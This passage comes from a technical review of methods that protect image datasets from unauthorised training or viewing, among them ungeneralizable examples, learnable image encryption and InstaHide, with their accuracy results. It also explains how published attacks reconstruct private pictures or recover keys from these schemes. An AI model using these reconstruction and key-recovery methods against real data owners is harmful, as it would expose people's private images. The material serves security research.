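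Whether the attack works depends on how the unauthorised network fails, which low accuracy alone doesn't show. A network scores near zero if it has learned ten classes well but swapped their names, and relabelling its answers corrects this. It also scores badly if its features no longer separate the classes, but relabelling can't fix that. The earlier results on wrong-class poisoning suggest the first kind of failure, since the networks confused the pairs of classes that the owner had chosen, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy by retraining only the last layer. A convincing test of DeadMap would therefore report the accuracy of the scraper's network after the best possible relabelling of its answers.

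A scraper can also ignore the permutation and try to remove the perturbation. The published labels are correct, so anyone who cleans the images well enough, for example with a diffusion model, has an ordinary labelled dataset.

### Ungeneralizable Examples: a network in place of a key

*Ungeneralizable Examples* ties permission to one network, defined by its architecture and starting weights. The laboratory trains that network on the altered photographs in the ordinary way. A network with the same architecture but different starting weights counts as unauthorised.

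The owner trains a generator, a network that takes a clean picture and returns an altered one. It changes each pixel value by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 10/255). The generator must meet three requirements at once.

*Matching gradients for the authorised network.* The owner first trains the authorised network on clean pictures and saves its weights at several points. The generator then learns to minimise

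average over saved weights and pictures of [1 − cos(gradient on the clean picture, gradient on the altered picture)]

Fowl and colleagues used the same kind of expression to steer training in a harmful direction, but here it keeps training on course. The laboratory starts from the same weights as the owner. If the altered pictures produce nearly the same gradient there as the originals, the first step leads to nearly the same new weights, where the gradients match again, and so on. A network that starts from different weights passes through weights at which the owner never matched the gradients.

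*Moving features away for other networks.* The owner can't know which network the scraper will use, so the method relies on CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into features that can be compared. For each picture, the generator minimises

−‖f(altered) − f(clean)‖² + ‖f(altered) − t(wrong)‖² + max(0, α − ‖f(altered) − t(true)‖²)

Here f gives the features of a picture, and t gives those of a phrase such as "a photo of a heron". The wrong class is the one whose phrase fits the clean picture least. The first term pushes the altered picture away from the original, the second pulls it towards the wrong phrase, and the third penalises it for staying within a margin α of the right phrase. In effect, this is adversarial poisoning in CLIP's feature space.

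*Blocking distillation.* A scraper who has the authorised network could train another network to copy its predictions on the altered pictures, a technique called *distillation*. To prevent this, the generator also minimises

loss of the authorised network on the altered picture − ω × (difference between its predictions and another network's)

The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both networks stay fixed while the generator searches for pictures that the authorised network still classifies correctly but for which the two networks' outputs differ.

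The results below are for an authorised ResNet-18. The unauthorised networks included another ResNet-18 with different starting weights.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Authorised accuracy | Other networks, ordinary training | Other networks, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.05% | 93.89% | 26.12–36.08% | 32.08–47.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.24% | 74.68% | 16.55–32.11% | 15.50–26.94% |
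| TinyImageNet | 63.08% | 59.54% | 15.79–22.75% | 19.69–24.42% |

The laboratory loses 1 to 4 points, more than with most of the reversible methods, and scores 35 to 46 points higher than the best unauthorised result.

Tests with some of the terms removed show how the requirements conflict. With the feature term alone, every network, including the authorised one, scored between 17% and 23% on CIFAR-10. Adding gradient matching restored the authorised network to 94.34% but also raised the others to between 46% and 75%, because other networks can also learn something from images that one network can learn from properly. With these two terms, distillation reached up to 87.10%. The third term reduced these figures to those in the table, helping against both ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and distillation.

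### If the authorised network leaks

The threat model in *Ungeneralizable Examples* lets the scraper see the authorised network's architecture and weights, but the experiments cover only a scraper who distils that network into a different one. A scraper who has the starting weights could more easily train from them exactly as the laboratory does, and should reach the same 93.89%. A scraper who has the finished weights already has a working bird classifier and doesn't need the photographs. The method rules out the first case by definition, because any network with the authorised architecture and starting weights counts as authorised.

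The starting weights therefore act as a key, and the owner has to keep them secret. This rules out the agency's most convenient choice, a standard ResNet-18 with public ImageNet weights, because any scraper could download them. The published tests also leave out adversarial training, diffusion purification and pretrained unauthorised networks, each of which defeated other perturbations, so 47.59% probably overstates the protection on CIFAR-10.

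Each extra authorised network weakens the protection further. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the owner authorised several ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights. The unauthorised network was a plain convolutional network that reaches 86.57% accuracy on clean data.

| Authorised networks | Average authorised accuracy | Unauthorised, ordinary training | Unauthorised, best distillation |
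|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.89% | 26.46% | 32.08% |
| 2 | 93.55% | 43.28% | 53.60% |
| 3 | 90.09% | 72.42% | 75.32% |

With three licensees, the scraper's model scores within 15 points of the authorised users' models. To produce the right gradients in several unrelated networks, the pictures probably have to keep most of their ordinary content, which any network can learn. The agency could instead give every licensee the same starting weights, but then a single leak of those weights would let anyone train on the collection.

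A similar weakness appeared when two owners each held five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and protected them separately for the same authorised network. That network averaged 93.44% accuracy after training on both parts, but an unauthorised ResNet-18 reached 69.60%, or 72.11% with distillation.

### Permission for one task

A customer who rents cloud servers to train a model has to upload the training pictures, and the provider could use them to train models for other purposes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Training Data Privacy Protection for Cloud-based Model Training*, add noise that keeps the pictures useful for the customer's task but spoils them for other tasks.

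They do this by controlling how the noise correlates with the labels of each task. Suppose the agency wants to allow training on species but not on habitat. It has 100 pictures of herons and 100 of gulls, with half of each species photographed on the coast and half inland. It adds one pattern to all the coastal pictures and another to all the inland ones. The patterns predict habitat perfectly, so a network trained on habitat labels can rely on them and learn little about coastlines. But they don't help predict species, so a network trained on species labels has to learn what the birds look like.

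Separating two tasks this way is easiest when their labels are nearly independent. If 80 of the herons were inland and 80 of the gulls were on the coast, the habitat pattern would predict species correctly 80% of the time, so it would become a shortcut for the permitted task too. The owner also has to know in advance which tasks to block.

Unlike the perturbations in DeadMap and *Ungeneralizable Examples*, this noise is also meant to hide the pictures from people. Wang and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.028 between protected and original pictures (identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). To limit the loss of accuracy on the permitted task, they optimise the noise to change the picture's features as little as possible. An additional *overflow matrix* keeps the protected pictures compatible with ordinary image encoding and transmission. Accuracy on the permitted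 task fell by about 1.8%, and the protection succeeded in 100% of their tests against unauthorised training. That success rate depends on the threshold for success, so it can't be compared directly with the unauthorised accuracies above.

### Non-transferable examples: new inputs for an existing model

*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also ties data to one network, but it protects pictures submitted to a trained model for prediction. Its *non-transferable examples* control which existing model can use a new input and do not control training.

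The method adds changes to each picture that barely affect the output of the authorised model's first layer. Suppose that layer adds two neighbouring pixel values. Raising one by 30 and lowering the other by 30 leaves the sum unchanged, so the rest of the model receives the same numbers. If another model's first layer subtracts the two values, its result changes by 60. For a real network, the owner uses singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation, to find all the directions that the first layer nearly cancels, then adds a random combination of them to each picture.

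The changes can therefore be large, and in the main tests their root-mean-square was about 25 levels out of 255. On altered ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 kept 80.2% accuracy, compared with 80.3% on unaltered ones, while four other models fell to 0.1% or less. The method worked less well for SwinV2, a vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and other models reached up to 12.9% on the pictures altered for it.

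Wang and colleagues also let attackers fine-tune networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures with correct labels. The networks still scored 10% to 11% on new altered pictures. That test doesn't measure their accuracy on clean photographs, which is what matters to an owner worried about unauthorised training.

### Choosing between a label map, a network and a task

The task-based method does not help the bird agency, because the scraper and the laboratory both want to train a species classifier, and noise that lets one train it also lets the other. The method suits an owner, such as a cloud customer, who trusts the recipient with one use of the data. The recipient needs no key for that use.

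The other two methods do distinguish between people, but they place different burdens on the licensee.

| | DeadMap | Ungeneralizable examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the licensee receives | A list of label pairs | An architecture and its starting weights |
| Choice of network | Open in principle, if the planted features transfer | Fixed by the owner |
| Effect of adding licensees | None, since all share one list | Weaker protection, unless all share the same weights |
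| How an outsider might get the secret | A leak, or inference from a few clean pictures | A leak |

A label map is much more convenient, but it hides very little information, and the scraper may be able to work it out from its failed network. Starting weights contain millions of random numbers that nobody can guess from the pictures' labels. With either secret, if a licence expires or a key leaks, the agency can perturb its photographs again with a new permutation or network, but the old secret will still work on every copy already downloaded.

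## Learnable image encryption: scrambling pixels and blocks with a key

The protected pictures described so far remain viewable because the agency wants to show them on its website. An owner may instead want to keep a collection private while someone else's computers train on it. Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, considered surveillance cameras, where the person who holds the recordings often isn't the one who trains the network. Handing over viewable footage would violate the privacy of the people in it, so Tanaka proposed scrambling the pictures with a secret key so that people can't recognise anything in them but a network can still learn from them.

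Suppose the bird agency also has unpublished photographs and rents a cloud server to train a classifier on them. The agency scrambles the photographs with a key before uploading them, leaves the species labels readable, and keeps the key to scramble later queries. InstaHide and NeuraCrypt have the same purpose but transform the pictures differently, and similar schemes encrypt the tokens of a text.

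### What a thief can do with the encrypted pictures

This kind of encryption does not stop training. A thief who copies the scrambled photographs and labels has the same data the server had and can train an equally accurate model, but its inputs must also be scrambled.

*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) gives CIFAR-10 results for models trained on images scrambled in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. The results for wrong keys are averages over 100 random keys.

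| Scrambling | Test pictures with the right key | Test pictures with a wrong key | Clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling pixel values | 92.58% | 20.15% | 27.77% |
| Reversing half the pixel values | 93.41% | 12.50% | 12.17% |
| Encrypting half the pixel values | 92.29% | 18.45% | 37.06% |

A thief without the key can therefore make little use of such a model as it stands. But these models received no further training. A thief who also has some clean, labelled bird photographs could continue training the model on them, and for one common type of network would have to change only a small part of it.

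### The operations on eight pixels

Take a grey picture four pixels wide and two high, and divide it into two blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. Reading each block from left to right and top to bottom, the key might change it as follows:

| Step | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 200, 210, 220, 230 |
| Pixel shuffling: take the values in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 | 30, 10, 40, 20 | 220, 200, 230, 210 |
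| Intensity reversal: replace v with 255 − v in positions 2 and 3 | 30, 245, 215, 20 | 220, 55, 25, 210 |
| Block permutation: swap the blocks | 220, 55, 25, 210 | 30, 245, 215, 20 |

In a colour picture, the key can also shuffle the colour channels. A pixel with red 180, green 120 and blue 60 might become red 120, green 60 and blue 180. Someone with the key can undo all these steps exactly, in reverse order.

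### From Tanaka's scheme to encryption-then-compression

Tanaka used blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and first split each 8-bit value into two 4-bit halves, so that 200 becomes 12 and 8 (12 × 16 + 8 = 200). A colour block therefore contains 96 numbers. The key reverses some of these numbers and shuffles them all, in the same way in every block. Shuffling whole pixels alone had left the outlines of objects recognisable.

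Tanaka also gave the network an extra first stage with filters that each cover exactly one block. The network reached 86.3% accuracy on encrypted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 88.4% on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.8% and 59.1%.

This design works poorly if the server augments the pictures after encryption, because shifting a picture by one pixel moves the blocks out of line with the filters. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks with Pixel-based Image Encryption Considering Data Augmentation* (Sirichotedumrong, Maekawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore leaves every pixel in place. For each pixel, the key determines which of the three colour values to invert and, optionally, how to reorder them. When the server augmented the pictures, ResNet-18 reached 86.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using both operations and an extra adaptation network, compared with 56.41% for Tanaka's scheme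 and 92.98% for clean pictures. Tanaka's scheme reached 85.84% when the owner augmented the pictures before encrypting them.

*Encryption-then-compression* (EtC) is older than either scheme, but researchers applied it to deep networks only later. Its inventors designed it for sending private photographs through social networks, which recompress everything they receive. EtC uses a key to shuffle blocks of typically 16 by 16 pixels, rotate or flip each one, invert all the values in some blocks, and reorder the colour channels of each block as a whole. Neighbouring pixels within a block stay neighbours, so JPEG compresses the result almost as well as the original.

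EtC doesn't reduce the accuracy of some older learning methods. Reversing pixel values of 10 and 40 gives 245 and 215, which still differ by 30, so reversal doesn't change the distances between pictures. Neither does moving pixels in the same way in every picture. A classifier that uses only those distances, such as one that looks for the most similar training pictures, therefore gives the same answers as before. Convolutional networks lose accuracy because they rely on how pixels are arranged across the whole picture.

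A 2020 extension of Tanaka's scheme added block permutation and let each block have its own key, which made the images harder to reconstruct but also harder to learn from.

### Why vision transformers tolerate a fixed shuffle

A vision transformer turns each patch of a picture, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list x of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colour values). It multiplies x by a matrix E of learned weights, called the *patch embedding*, and the rest of the network uses only the result, Ex.

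Let P be the matrix that shuffles the numbers in a patch according to the key. The encrypted patch is then Px. If the network uses EP⁻¹ as its embedding instead of E, it calculates

(EP⁻¹)(Px) = E(P⁻¹P)x = Ex

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. For example, let x = (5, 7) and E = (2, 3), so Ex = 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If the key swaps the two pixels, the patch becomes (7, 5), and swapping the weights as well gives 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31.

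Intensity reversal causes no difficulty either. Since 255 − v is −v plus a constant, the embedding can compensate by changing the sign of a weight and adjusting the constant it adds. P can be any invertible matrix. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies each patch by a secret matrix of this kind.

Block permutation requires a second adjustment. A transformer adds a *position embedding* to each patch, a list of numbers representing the patch's place in the picture. It otherwise treats the patches as an unordered set, so if the position embeddings move with the blocks, each patch keeps its original position information and the classification doesn't change. Qi, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer*, identified both properties as reasons to combine transformers with block-wise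 encryption.

An authorised user need not lose any accuracy with a fixed key, provided the encryption blocks match the patches. A transformer trained from random weights should do equally well with or without the shuffle, because random weights in a different order are still random. But a pretrained model starts with an embedding for unshuffled patches. In *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025) measured the effect on encrypted CIFAR-10 pictures. A fine-tuning method that froze the embedding reached 90.05% accuracy, and the same method with a trainable embedding reached 96.35%. On clean pictures, the two versions reached 98.36% and 97.98%.

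The owner can also apply the key to the pretrained model before uploading it. *Privacy-Preserving Clothing Classification using Vision Transformer for Thermal Comfort Estimation* (2026) transforms both the images and the model with one key and reports no loss of accuracy. *Learnable Cube Based Video Encryption for Privacy Preserving Action Recognition* (2024) scrambles a transformer so it can recognise actions in encrypted videos without fine-tuning.

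Transforming the model can reveal the key. If the owner starts from a public model, the server can download the original E and compare it with the uploaded EP⁻¹. The two matrices contain the same columns in a different order, so matching the columns reveals P.

The same algebra helps a thief who trained a transformer on the encrypted images, because the model needs only a new patch embedding, and perhaps new position embeddings, to work on clean images. The patch embedding has about 590,000 weights, less than 1% of the model. Lin and colleagues adapted a model from clean to encrypted images by training only 0.71 million parameters, and the thief would do the reverse. But they used the full CIFAR-10 training set, so their result doesn't show how few clean images would be enough.

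### Accuracy with one key

Qi and colleagues compared published schemes with their own, which shuffles an image's blocks and the pixels within each quarter of a block. All test images had the same kind of encryption as the training images.

| Scheme and network | CIFAR-10, encrypted | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, encrypted | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka, convolutional | 94.49% | 96.70% | 75.48% | 83.59% |
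| Extended Tanaka, convolutional | 83.06% | 96.70% | 62.97% | 83.59% |
| EtC, convolutional | 85.94% | 96.70% | 61.90% | 83.59% |
| Pixel-wise, ResNet-18 | 92.03% | 95.53% | – | – |
| Qi and colleagues, vision transformer | 96.64% | 99.11% | 84.42% | 92.48% |

The transformer has the highest accuracy on encrypted pictures, but it had the advantage of pretraining on a large version of ImageNet. Compared with its accuracy on clean pictures, it loses 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, about as much as the convolutional network with Tanaka's scheme. Convolutional networks lose much more with the other two schemes that permute blocks, at 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and over 20 on CIFAR-100.

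In an independent test on larger photographs, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (*Beyond Classification*, August 2026) trained ResNet-34 from random weights to recognise 15 animal species. They gave it neither the key nor an adaptation layer, which is roughly a thief's position. Accuracy was 87.00% on clean pictures. On pictures encrypted with Tanaka's scheme, its extension or EtC, it stayed well above the 6.67% expected from guessing. EtC worked better with larger blocks, and Tanaka's scheme with smaller ones.

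Classification tolerates encryption better than some other tasks, though. When Ranke and colleagues trained networks to estimate how far a picture had been rotated, the extended Tanaka scheme seriously impaired performance at every block size. An owner who wants a model to locate birds in a photograph, as well as name them, may lose much more performance than the table indicates.

### Disposable keys

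If several owners want to pool their pictures, a shared key is inconvenient, and one leak exposes everybody. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* lets each owner encrypt every picture with a new random key and then throw the key away. A pretrained transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Encryption | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.68% |
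| One key for everything | 88.10% |
| New key for each picture | 82.71% |
| New key for each picture, pixels shuffled but blocks left in place | 82.53% |
| New key for each picture, blocks permuted but pixels left in place | 91.39% |

The single-key figure is 8 points below the 96.16% that Lin and colleagues got by fine-tuning all of a transformer's weights on encrypted pictures. They trained for 200 passes instead of 20, which probably explains part of the difference. With new keys, almost all the extra loss comes from shuffling pixels. No single embedding can undo a shuffle that keeps changing, so the network has to rely on properties that don't depend on pixel order, such as the average colour of a patch.

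This is harder than it looks on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The researchers enlarged them to 224 pixels, so a 16-pixel patch covers only about 2.3 original pixels in each direction, and shuffling it destroys little detail. Ranke and colleagues also tested a fresh random shuffle in every block of their animal photographs. Accuracy stayed near its level on clean images when the blocks were small, but fell to 27.75% when the shuffle covered the whole picture.

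*Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) compromises by using one shared key for the order of the blocks and a new key per picture for the pixels. Accuracy stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10 but dropped more on 30 classes of TinyImageNet, whose pictures have twice the resolution. Shuffling pixels within smaller areas improved accuracy.

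Disposable keys protect privacy better but make theft easier. A model that accepts pictures encrypted with any key also accepts pictures encrypted with a thief's own key. The thief can train on the stolen files, encrypt new bird photographs with a random key and get the same 82.71% accuracy as an authorised user. In the compromise scheme, the thief also needs the order of the blocks. But the owner uploads a pretrained model whose position embeddings are in that order, so anyone who copies this model can try to recover the order by comparing it with the public version.

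### Reconstructing pictures without the key

In a *ciphertext-only attack*, the attacker knows the scheme and has encrypted pictures, but has neither the key nor any matching originals. Pixel-wise encryption is especially vulnerable. In *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Sirichotedumrong, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019) trained a network to reverse it. The network succeeded when all pictures shared a key but failed when each had its own, so they concluded that separate keys made the scheme robust. Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the scheme was not robust even with separate keys.

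Their simplest attack reverses every value above 127. If two neighbouring pixels in dark water have the values 60 and 62, and the key turns the second into 193, the attack turns it back into 62. In a bright sky, it turns neighbouring values of 200 and 202 into 55 and 53, which are wrong but still nearly equal. Edges and outlines reappear because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A more careful version tries all 48 possible changes to each pixel (eight choices of reversal and six colour orders) and keeps the result closest to a neighbour it has already decrypted.

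*Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2020) measures the structural similarity between original pictures and those reconstructed by attacks. A simple attack scored about 0.46 on pixel-wise encryption, whether or not the pictures shared a key. On Tanaka's scheme, the same attack scored 0.11, but a generative network trained on encrypted pictures and unrelated clean ones scored 0.72.

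These attacks recovered nothing useful from schemes that also permute the blocks. EtC's blocks, however, are intact pieces of the picture, so a program can try to reassemble them like a jigsaw puzzle. Smaller blocks, more blocks and compression all make this harder.

*Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* took another approach in 2023. That attack does not try to recover the exact picture. It assumes that the attacker knows what kind of pictures the owner has, such as faces:

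1. Collect similar public pictures and encrypt them with random keys.
2. Train a generative model to produce each clean picture, using its encrypted version as a guide.
3. Give the trained model the owner's encrypted pictures.

The attacker's keys don't have to match the owner's. CLIP, the model that turns pictures into comparable features, often gives similarity scores above 0.9 to two versions of the same picture encrypted with different keys. From EtC pictures, the attack generated faces with the right skin colour, gender, beard or glasses. A classifier for 40 facial attributes was correct 80.49% of the time on the better set of reconstructions and 91.71% on the originals. The 80.49% overstates the attack's success, because some attributes, such as baldness, are so rare that always answering "no" would usually be correct.

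| Scheme | Permutes blocks? | Earlier ciphertext-only attacks | 2023 generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | No | Recovered recognisable pictures | A few features, some of them wrong |
| Pixel-wise | No | Recovered outlines | Realistic faces with similar traits |
| EtC | Yes | Failed | Facial traits, but only general style for ImageNet |
| Extended Tanaka | Yes | Failed | Little beyond an average face |

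The extended Tanaka scheme resisted attacks best, and it had the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the comparison by Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues' own scheme resisted three of the earlier attacks, but the 2023 study didn't test that scheme.

### Why a large key space does not settle security

The scheme of Qi and colleagues has 196! × 64!, or about 2¹⁵¹¹, possible keys for a 224 by 224 pixel image, while AES, the standard cipher, has at most 2²⁵⁶. But a large number of keys only stops an attacker from trying them all. A newspaper cryptogram that replaces each letter with another has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys, and people still solve it by hand because they can work out one letter at a time.

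Pixel-wise encryption fails for the same reason. A 96-by-96-pixel image has 48⁹²¹⁶ possible keys, a number with over 15,000 digits, but Chang and Case's attack treats each pixel separately, so it needs only about 442,000 trials (48 × 9,216).

Shuffling every block the same way also leaves statistical traces. Two positions that were neighbours in the original hold similar values in most blocks, or opposite values if the key inverted one of them. With thousands of pictures, an attacker can calculate which positions vary together and rebuild the block's layout.

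A leaked original makes the attacker's job even easier. In the eight-pixel example, the encrypted picture begins with 220, 55, 25, 210. Someone who has the original will find 220 and 210 only in the second block, so the blocks must have changed places. The values 55 and 25 don't occur in the original, but 255 − 55 = 200 and 255 − 25 = 230 do, so those two values were inverted. Here, one original and its encrypted copy reveal the whole key, which would also decrypt every other picture if the key were shared. Real pictures contain repeated values, but they also have many more blocks to compare. An attacker who can get a picture of their own choice encrypted can avoid repeats. For the version of Tanaka's scheme that Chang and Case analysed, one specially made block with 48 distinct values is enough.

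Using a new key for every picture prevents an attacker from reusing a recovered key, but the generative attack does not involve recovering one. Under the standard cryptographic definition, a cipher is secure if nobody without the key can tell the encrypted versions of two pictures apart better than by guessing, even after seeing many other encrypted examples. No learnable encryption of this kind can meet that definition, however many keys it uses, because it lets a network without the key sort encrypted herons from encrypted gulls.

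## Secret mixing and random-network encodings

Scrambling pixels with a key rearranges or inverts the values within one picture. An owner can also blend several pictures together or pass each one through a secret neural network. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, call the general approach *instance encoding*. The owner transforms each item with secret randomness or a secret function and publishes the results with their labels, so anyone can train an ordinary model on them.

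If the bird agency uploaded its unpublished photographs in this form, an attacker might still recover them, or might train a good bird classifier on the encodings without seeing the originals. An encoding can prevent one of these attacks and still allow the other.

### InstaHide: blending pictures and flipping signs

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, wanted hospitals to be able to train a shared model without revealing their patients' scans. They first shift each picture's pixel values so that they average zero, which makes some values negative. To encode a private picture, the owner does the following:

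1. Pick another private picture at random, and k − 2 pictures from a large public collection such as ImageNet. The recommended k is 4, 5 or 6.
2. Draw k random weights that add up to 1. In the experiments, no weight exceeded 0.65, and the two private pictures together received at least 0.3.
3. Multiply each picture by its weight and add the results, pixel by pixel.
4. Toss a coin for every pixel value, and reverse the value's sign if the coin lands heads.
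5. Mix the labels of the two private pictures with the same weights. The public pictures contribute no label.

Here is an example with three pixels and k = 4:

| | Weight | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private heron | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Private gull | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Public picture A | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Public picture B | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
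| Weighted sum | | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Random sign | | − | + | − |
| Published value | | −0.32 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

The published label is 0.4 heron and 0.3 gull. The owner re-encodes every picture for each pass over the data, with new partners, weights and signs, so there is no lasting key to store or leak.

Huang, Song and colleagues showed that blending alone would not be secure. If an attacker multiplies two blends pixel by pixel and adds up the products, the total tends to be larger when the blends share a picture. The attacker can then average the blends that share a picture to recover it. Random signs disrupt this comparison. The designers estimated that an attacker would have to try either every combination of public pictures (about 10¹⁴ for k = 4 and ten million pictures) or every possible pattern of signs.

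### Accuracy for the owner and for a thief

The table gives the accuracy of models trained on InstaHide encodings. When the test pictures are also encoded, the model averages its predictions over ten encodings of each picture.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 94.8% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Private pictures only, k = 4 | Encoded | 91.4% | 73.2% | 72.6% |
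| Private pictures only, k = 4 | Clean | 91.2% | 73.1% | 1.4% |
| Private and public, k = 4 | Encoded | 90.3% | 72.8% | – |
| Private and public, k = 4 | Clean | 90.7% | 73.2% | – |
| Private and public, k = 6 | Encoded | 89.6% | 72.1% | – |
| Private and public, k = 6 | Clean | 89.8% | 71.9% | – |

With InstaHide, authorised users lose between 3 and 6 points of accuracy, and encoding adds less than 5% to the training time. But a thief who trains on stolen encodings does equally well. On CIFAR-10, the thief's classifier recognises about 90% of unencoded pictures. On ImageNet, the model fails on unencoded pictures, but the thief can encode those too, as with disposable keys. InstaHide therefore offers the agency no protection against unauthorised training. Its designers never claimed it would prevent such training, though they did claim that it hid the pictures.

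### Recovering the private pictures

Carlini and colleagues disproved that claim in the same year, with an attack in three stages.

*Cancelling the signs.* Reversing a value's sign doesn't change its size, so the attacker takes absolute values and never has to guess the pattern of signs. In the example, the published values −0.32, −0.13 and 0.19 become 0.32, 0.13 and 0.19, which would be the same however the coins had landed. Only the original sign of each blended value remains hidden.

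*Grouping the encodings.* A picture with very high or low values in some places tends to give the blends that contain it large values in the same places. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to use these traces to recognise pairs of encodings that share a private picture. They made the training encodings themselves from public images, so they knew which pairs matched, and the network reached 91% accuracy. They then compared every pair of published encodings and gathered similar ones into groups, one for each private picture. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96%. A standard matching algorithm then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups, since each contains two private pictures.

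*Solving for the pictures.* The mixed label gives away the weights of the two private pictures. A label of 0.4 heron and 0.3 gull means weights of 0.4 and 0.3. If both pictures show herons, the label gives only the total, and the attacker assumes equal halves. For the first pixel in the example, the attacker now knows that

|0.4 × heron value + 0.3 × gull value + noise| = 0.32

where the noise is whatever the public pictures added. The attack looks for private pictures that keep this noise as small as possible across all the encodings. With the true values, the private part is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.26. The noise is then 0.06 if the blended value was positive, or −0.58 if it was negative. The attack picks the smaller one, 0.06, which is correct here. One equation can't determine two unknown pixels, but each private picture appears in many encodings with different partners, and gradient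 descent adjusts all the private pictures to fit all the equations together.

The designers had published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures with k = 6, their strongest setting. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 pictures in under an hour. A CIFAR-10 test of the same size took about two hours on a graphics card and two on an ordinary processor. The attackers trained the first network once and reused it, and these times don't appear to include that training.

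Mixing in more pictures does not improve protection, because the sum of many public pictures behaves more like simple random noise, which the attack handles better. Publishing only one encoding of each picture does not help either if the attacker has the public collection. Carlini and colleagues attacked such encodings by training a generative network to guess the missing signs, then repeatedly subtracting the public picture that most resembled the blend. With k = 4 and 9,900 public pictures, they identified all three public partners in 69 of 100 encodings, which left an almost perfect copy of the private picture.

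In a later version of their paper, Huang, Song and colleagues accepted that the attack had solved the challenge, but noted that its running time grows with the cube of the number of private pictures, so a large collection would be much harder to attack. They also expected most users to choose federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own computer and shares only weight updates, so an attacker would first have to reconstruct the encodings from those updates. Cubic growth does limit the grouping attack, but the running time of the attack on single encodings grows only in proportion to the data. The federated learning argument doesn't apply to an owner who uploads or publishes the encodings.

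### What a useful encoding cannot hide

The break applied to one design, but Carlini and colleagues also proved theorems about all encodings of this kind, using the standard cryptographic definition of privacy. In their version of that definition, the attacker chooses two pictures with the same label and must tell which one the owner encoded.

Suppose models trained on the encodings can learn many unrelated yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the bird is flying or whether there is water in the background. The attacker encodes their own labelled pictures and trains one model for each question. They then run all the models on the owner's encoding and compare the answers with the true answers for one of the two candidates. Most of the answers agree if the owner encoded that candidate, while about half disagree if the owner encoded the other one.

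Let ε be the models' average error rate on encoded pictures, and let γ be a share of the answers on which a randomly chosen picture disagrees at least 99% of the time. The attacker rejects the candidate when the disagreement reaches γ. The theorem guarantees that

(rejection rate when the candidate is wrong) − (rejection rate when it is right) ≥ 0.99 − ε/γ

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, the difference is at least 0.74, so the attacker identifies the right picture at least 87% of the time. The encoding becomes less private as the models become more accurate.

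Another theorem covers encodings of a whole dataset and assumes only that a model trained on them reaches 51% accuracy. If two datasets are labelled by opposite rules, an attacker can tell their encodings apart by training a model on either one and checking which rule it learned. Changing one picture at a time turns one dataset into the other in about 3n steps for n pictures. Since the encodings of the two datasets are easy to tell apart, at least one step must make a detectable difference of about 1/(3n). For 50,000 pictures that is 1 in 150,000, which violates the definition but is of little use to a real attacker.

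These results also show only that an attacker can tell two known candidates apart, not that they can reconstruct an unknown picture, and Carlini and colleagues say that privacy against reconstruction remains possible. The theorem about many questions doesn't apply to an encoding made for a single task. For example, an owner could replace every heron photograph with the word "heron", which is private and perfectly learnable, but an owner who can do that for new photographs already has the classifier. The theorems also don't cover an encoding that keeps using one secret key. More recent work uses weaker definitions of privacy. *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, Suh and Devadas, 2024) measures privacy against reconstruction and against attempts to learn whether a particular item was in the dataset, and reports a better balance of privacy and usefulness than earlier accounting methods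 gave.

### NeuraCrypt: a secret random network

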